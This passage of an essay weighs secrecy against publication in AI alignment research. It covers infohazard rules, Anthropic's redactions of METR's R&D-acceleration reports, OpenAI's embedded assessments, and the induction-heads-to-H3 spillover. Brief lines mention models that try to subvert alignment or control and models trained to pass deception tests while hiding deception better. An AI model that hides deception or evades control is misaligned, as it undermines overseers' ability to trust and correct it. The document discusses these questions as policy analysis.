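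The commenter then restated the rule more exactly. If someone tells a researcher a fact that they consider dangerous, the researcher must not repeat it until the date when the researcher would have learned it anyway. For example, a researcher who hears in March about a result that they would have found on their own in June can discuss it from June onwards.

That date is hard to determine because it depends on what would have happened without the conversation. Ruthenis admitted that a listener might half-consciously drift towards research that uncovers the secret again, and would then believe they had found it independently. The rule also doesn't stop the listener from using the secret to speed up their own AI research.

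### What AI companies redact

AI companies now give a similar reason for withholding information, but they want to keep it from their competitors. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let the independent evaluator METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these details might help rival developers move faster.

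Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR described every redaction that mattered to this judgement. Readers can see that METR and Anthropic may disagree about the threshold, but they can examine only part of the evidence.

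In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) especially regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had observed no bottleneck that would keep AI research from speeding up further, which is among the most important findings for anyone estimating how much time is left. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all, and he wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

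OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Staff from these organisations will examine parts of OpenAI's safety work from the inside and publish their findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Many safety researchers were disappointed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the restrictions with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would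 grant.

Apollo Research considered it essential that OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Conjecture had a comparable rule that employees should admit, if asked directly, that they follow a policy of hiding some things. Such openness makes secrets less safe if, as the sceptic in Kosoy's thread believed, a secret is safest when nobody suspects it exists. But without it, readers of an assessment could not tell whether there was no evidence or a company had removed it.

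### Unpublished alignment research

Anthropic's redactions concern how fast AI research is advancing, but companies may also be holding back findings about alignment. In May, the researcher Daniel Tan suggested in *Notes* (2026) that they probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish. He thought publishing it would reveal too much about capabilities secrets, such as their methods of post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. He mentioned Anthropic's post about how it shapes Claude's motivations, which he found bare, as a possible example.

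This is conjecture, since Tan cited no document or insider. A company might also publish a short post because it has little to report or no time to write more. Still, the overlap between alignment and capabilities that worried Kosoy gives some reason to expect such a store. A company that makes a model more honest by changing its training may be unable to explain the improvement without describing that training.

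An earlier forum post argued that this might lead researchers outside the companies to repeat work that a company had already finished, or study designs that it had abandoned. The post proposed that a group of AI safety labs open their unpublished research to outsiders who sign non-disclosure and non-compete agreements, without employing them. One problem is that academics need to publish, so mainly independent researchers would join. Another is that each new member might leak. By Conjecture's formula, adding ten people to a group of five, each 95% reliable, would cut the chance of keeping a secret from 77% to 46%.

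### Safety or commercial advantage?

An organisation may withhold a result for safety, because it believes the world would be worse off if others had it, or for commercial advantage, because it believes the organisation itself would be worse off. Both reasons apply to a cheaper way to train a powerful model, because competitors who learned of it would win customers and might also bring dangerous AI closer.

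MIRI is a nonprofit, so it had no market to protect, although its reasons included convenience as well as safety. Conjecture's safety and commercial motives are harder to separate, because an ordinary company would also want to hide every item on its list of presumed infohazards. But Conjecture allowed employees to share secrets with people at other alignment organisations and planned to give outsiders a say in what it published, which a company only protecting its business would have little reason to do.

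Anthropic gave both reasons at once. On 4 December 2026 Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, told a committee of the British House of Commons in a letter that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White also mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Such a limit would presumably bind Anthropic too, so his proposal is some evidence that the company cares about the pace of AI as well as its own lead, though it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed any particular passage.

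Someone who could read the removed passages might check whether publishing each one would help anyone build more powerful AI. The safety reason would not cover a passage that would only hurt Anthropic's business. Even withholding a passage that would help only partly fits Kosoy's purpose, because she wanted to keep results from AI developers, and Anthropic is one. Withholding it may slow Anthropic's competitors, but Anthropic can still use the information to build more powerful models.

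The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". He accepted there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but asked for the full report in confidence by 11 December. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so its copy would help other developers only if someone leaked it. If Anthropic refuses because it fears a leak, Byrne still won't know whether it is trying to protect the public or to stay ahead of its competitors.

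## Does withholding alignment research do more good than harm?

Withholding a result protects the public only if publishing it would have done harm, and researchers rarely find out whether it would have. The best-documented case comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a mechanism that language models use to continue patterns. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, hoped that understanding such mechanisms would help them fix safety problems in current models and anticipate problems in later ones. Within a year, other researchers had used their work to design a more efficient kind of language model.

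### From induction heads to H3

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models use attention, which compares each token with earlier ones and takes information from those that matter. An induction head is a part of the attention mechanism that detects repetition. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it finds the earlier "cat", checks which token followed it, and makes "sat" more likely. The rule works for any tokens, even random ones, so a model can apply it to text unlike anything in its training data.

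Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better when given more of it. When they disabled these heads in small models, much of the ability disappeared. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, applied this work to state space models, an alternative to attention. A state space model keeps a running memory of fixed size instead of looking back at earlier tokens. It therefore needs little compute to process long texts, but such models were worse at language than attention models. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two tests. In the induction-head test, the model must recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a",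 and must answer "2".

Existing state space models did badly, so the group designed a layer called H3 to pass. It has a short memory for the last few tokens and a long one for the whole text. When the model reads "2", the short memory shows that the previous token was "a", and the layer stores the "2" in the long memory. When "a" appears again, the layer releases the "2". H3 also predicted ordinary web text much better than its predecessors. The last column gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for larger models of about 125 million parameters.

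| Design | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3's advantage is that its computing time grows more slowly with text length than attention's. For a text of N tokens and a model whose internal vectors contain d numbers, attention typically takes time proportional to N²d, while an H3 layer takes time proportional to d²N + dN log N. If a text grows from 1,024 tokens to 65,536, N² grows 4,096-fold, N log N about 102-fold, and d²N 64-fold.

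The interpretability work mainly gave Fu and colleagues a reason to care about these tests. They credit associative recall itself to a different paper, and they say the design of the H3 layer was loosely inspired by linear attention, an approximation of attention that needs less compute.

The tests were useful for more than one design. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made them harder and described them as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They found that designs ranked the same way on these small tests as on a large collection of real text, so developers could compare designs with little computation before training a large model. Their design, Hyena, ran 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 64,000 tokens. It also matched the quality of a standard model with 20% less training computation, though only at sizes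 below a billion parameters.

### How much has H3 mattered?

*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits H3 with first closing most of the gap with attention in language. H3's main remaining weakness was that its memory followed the same fixed rule for every token. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) let each token influence what the model keeps and forgets. They built Mamba partly from H3's design, and induction heads were one of the two test tasks that guided the change.

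Companies then mixed Mamba layers with attention. Jamba, for example, has about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. According to *CLASP* (2026), such hybrids match or surpass pure attention models on standard benchmarks and cost much less to train and run, and the recent Nemotron 3 family is among the best at hard multi-step tasks. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 model releases and found hybrids becoming more common, although the strongest open models still look up earlier tokens directly. Defenders of publishing can no longer safely argue, as they could when alignment researchers first debated H3, that no advance credited to interpretability has reached the best models.

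Still, the induction-heads paper probably had less influence than the family tree suggests. Fu and colleagues also tested hybrids with two attention layers each. The H3 hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 19.8 for a hybrid of the older Gated State Spaces. H3 improved on the older design by 3.0 points without attention but only 0.2 with it, and today's hybrids include attention. Mamba is a better design than H3, so the comparison doesn't carry over exactly.

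Efficient models also advanced through linear attention. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) reported in *Kimi Linear* that a hybrid based on linear attention outperformed full attention in like-for-like comparisons. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes the 2026 model Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of that hybrid, with this kind of attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Linear attention is older than H3, so engineers might have built models that handle long texts efficiently at about the same time without help from interpretability.

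Nobody knows how much Anthropic's paper sped up other developers. People also discuss this case because the spillover is visible, so it is weak evidence about the interpretability papers that developers ignored. Nor does it show how much the paper helped alignment, which Kosoy's test would require researchers to weigh against the harm.

Some researchers want more such cases. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, cites improvements that came from studying attention and urges colleagues to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. Anyone who shares Kosoy's worry would see success at this as harmful.

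### Publishing by degrees

The H3 paper was one reason two alignment researchers wrote a forum post about whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research. They thought publishing was good unless it advanced capabilities more than alignment. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's work, which newcomers can't do if they never see it. Papers also bring academics into the field, and authors check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it.

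Publishing alignment research could do harm in ways other than inspiring new designs. Interpretability tools could help developers see sooner whether a change to a model has worked, which would let them try more changes. Publishing a test for deception could make it unreliable, if developers train their models to pass it and the models only become better at hiding deception.

The two researchers knew of very few capability gains from interpretability, but this did not reassure them. A method that explains a model well enough to make it safe will probably also show how to improve it, so the lack of harm may only mean that the methods don't work well yet. They also expected a few decisions to account for most of the impact, good or bad, so someone who has published five minor findings without incident has learned little about whether to publish a major one.

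Their proposal was differential publishing, which means choosing how widely to circulate a result based on how much it could advance capabilities. Researchers can share a result with a few trusted people in a private document, post it on an alignment forum, upload it to a public preprint server, or present it at a large conference. Risky work would start with the trusted group, while safe work would go straight to a wide audience. A new theory of how networks learn might be risky, but another example of a known mechanism is almost certainly safe. The scheme resembles Conjecture's levels of disclosure, except that authors decide for themselves and nobody can discipline them. It can also fail by accident, since a popular social-media thread can expose thousands of machine-learning researchers to a forum post.

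The post included several colleagues' opinions. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the induction-heads paper, wanted a large, thriving field and feared that secrecy would paralyse it. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve models without helping anyone understand them, but not try to trace every indirect effect. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a dangerous breakthrough. Another contributor would publish almost everything, because they thought many other things were more worrying than interpretability.

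Stephen Casper questioned whether anyone should do work that is too risky to publish, which is close to Kosoy's advice not to start research that one would have to keep secret. He added that many methods for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse, and that researchers should be especially willing to publish those methods.

A contributor who favoured secrecy thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. Today's designs came largely from guesswork, so people with that much understanding could probably improve them enormously. He wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they had anything dangerous to share. Soares, who had explained MIRI's secrecy in 2018, wanted a large community that shares findings freely among its members, keeps them from everyone else,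 and promises not to use them to advance capabilities.

Soares and Nanda both thought the field was still far from dangerous insights, and both wanted it to grow. But Soares expected researchers to stumble on serious capability improvements before they learned enough to make AI safe, and he thought they would have to stop publishing openly before that happened. As with Kosoy's endgame, someone would have to recognize in time that this point was near. A field that had grown by publishing freely would also have many members who had never agreed to stop.

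### The case for telling almost nobody

A 2024 forum post went much further, proposing that researchers share AI ideas only in private with trusted alignment researchers, and keep them to themselves if they had nobody to tell. Capabilities research has more people and far more money than alignment research, and the author thought it was also the easier task. A few changes would turn almost any design for a safe AI into a design for an unsafe one, so a finding that helps one field usually helps the other.

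The author added that alignment researchers may already have more of the ideas they need, because people who think carefully enough to see the danger may also think more carefully about AI. If so, publishing mostly helps other AI researchers catch up. The author also rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, since an idea known to 85% of the relevant people can still spread to the rest. The author conceded that alignment is harder to solve without open discussion, but preferred that to the current situation.

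One critic replied that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that people think best when they aren't afraid to speak. The critic also asked where the rule would stop, since it could cover software that composes music, which attracts money to AI, studies of primate vision, which might inspire better networks, and perhaps even Alan Turing's papers.

Other critics argued that the post overrates ideas. Like the researcher who defended obscurity, they thought developers would ignore most untested proposals. In their view, developers don't know which ideas are correct, so an alignment researcher who publishes an untested one gives them very little.

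The H3 case partly supports these critics, but it also shows a danger they overlooked. The induction-heads paper helped researchers choose small tests that could separate good designs from bad ones, although it did not contain a better design itself. By the critics' own account, a way to tell which ideas work is worth more than another idea. A cautious researcher might therefore scrutinize a new test or measurement more closely than a speculative design.

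### What secrecy does to researchers

In 2023, a researcher who had worked at Conjecture made the most thorough case against secrecy, which he had favoured when he entered the field. He had often heard colleagues describe an idea as extremely dangerous. When they told him the idea, he sometimes recognised it from papers that were several years old and had reported mixed results.

He thought secrecy caused such mistakes. People who keep an idea to themselves don't hear that somebody has already tried it. They have little reason to spend days searching the literature for an idea they don't plan to pursue, and testing it would feel like capabilities research. Even a search could mislead them, because failed experiments rarely get published, and an apparent gap may be an obvious idea that several doctoral students tried and abandoned. After having a few such ideas, a researcher may conclude that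 dangerous discoveries are easy to make.

Status makes the problem worse because a person who claims to have a dangerous idea seems both brilliant and responsible, and colleagues can't check the claim without seeing the idea. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank. Leaders can defend a bad decision by saying their reasons are too dangerous to share, keep employees from comparing notes about misconduct, or threaten a whistleblower for breaking the rules. This account draws on one person's observations and on abuses he thought possible. It names no cases, so outsiders can't tell how common these problems are.

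He did not want to abolish secrecy. Someone who discovers a completely new way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep quiet about it. But he would let people call an idea infohazardous only if it met four conditions:

- strong evidence shows that it advances capabilities more than a typical NeurIPS paper
- it works on real systems at scale
- machine-learning researchers don't already know it
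- it has no implications for safety that could justify sharing it

These conditions would prevent most false alarms, but they would also have allowed publication of the induction-heads paper, because it reported no improvement to any model and its purpose was safety. The last condition is the most limiting because it restricts the rule to pure capabilities research, while Kosoy was asking about results that help both alignment and capabilities.

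Another alignment researcher objected to the condition about real systems. He compared today's AI to an aeroplane, and the AI that will transform the world to a rocket that nobody has built. Inventing rocket fuel would be important progress, but the fuel wouldn't improve any aeroplane, and early rockets wouldn't fly at all. He thought some theoretical neuroscience was like this. A full understanding of the brain would show people how to build powerful AI, but one piece of it may do nothing impressive until the others are in place.

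He also thought that a correct guess about the next great advance was more dangerous coming from a famous researcher than from an unknown one. He suggested that an alignment researcher could often just wait and work on something else if capabilities researchers would probably publish the idea soon anyway. The researcher loses little by waiting if there is other useful work to do, and nothing if the idea is wrong. But waiting works only if somebody else does publish, and it leaves the researcher without feedback in the meantime.

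### Telling people what AI can do

Secrecy can also hide how capable existing systems are. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano argued that researchers should publish their tests of AI models, the results, and some details of the agents they test (language models with software that lets them act in several steps). He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of publishing are five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI.

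One reason is that such tests mainly inform governments and the public, who often don't know what language models can do, while the people who build them already know roughly. Companies may also take too few precautions if they underestimate their own systems. A paper on how attention works, by contrast, is mainly useful to people who build models.

Christiano also thought the harm from acceleration was smaller than people feared. He guessed that if more investment in agents now brings progress forward by one day, slower progress later would return about half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. Later days are also worth more, since researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will pay more attention. If a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, the half day gained later exactly makes up for the day lost. If it is worth four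 times as much, the net gain is equivalent to one extra day now.

The calculation depends on how much of that time is recovered. Christiano considered anything from none to nine-tenths of a day plausible, and if none is recovered, the trade is a loss. He was also writing about a neglected area with easy improvements left to make. His argument doesn't justify publishing a new training method, and he advised against deliberately speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

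### Which field gains more?

The disagreement is mostly about whether publishing a safety finding helps capabilities research more than it helps alignment. Supporters of secrecy argue that because far more readers build AI than align it, any finding both groups can use will mostly help the builders.

But because the capabilities field is so large, each new finding may also matter less to it. If developers already have twenty workable ways to improve a model, another may change little, whereas alignment researchers with no workable way to detect deception could gain a lot from finding one. Christiano similarly thought that efforts to speed up AI were already running into diminishing returns. Under the ratio rule from Kosoy's thread, a finding can be worth publishing even if it helps capabilities more than alignment. It only needs a higher ratio of alignment benefit to capabilities benefit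 than the rest of the world's research, which does little for alignment.

There is little evidence about how alignment research is actually used. In the discussion of H3, one participant thought many more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment, and could think of only one new alignment method that had come from it, which steers a model by adding numbers to its internal activity. Others mentioned a similar method and some work on editing facts inside models. These examples came from memory, and even a proper count would not distinguish minor improvements from major ones.

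The same participant thought Anthropic's findings were useful to anyone who built attention models, because it had studied how they work in general. Research on what a particular model values, and how to change those values, would be more useful for alignment, in the participant's view. A critic replied that narrow projects can miss problems nobody has thought of yet, and that a model's values may be easier to find once somebody understands the network as a whole.

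AI systems that do research could change the value of secrecy. Christiano expected them eventually to do much of the intellectual work, which would make time later on more valuable but also harder to regain, and he thought the two effects cancelled out. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast makes the question more pressing. Suppose withholding an idea would once have delayed its use by two years. If AI doubles the speed of all research, including alignment research, the delay would shrink to one year, but as much alignment work would get done in that year as in the original two. But legislators, whose work would not speed up, would have half as much time.

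If AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, any time gained through secrecy yields less alignment work. AI agents may also weaken the argument that untested ideas are harmless, because a company whose agents can test thousands of published proposals no longer needs a famous researcher to identify the promising ones.
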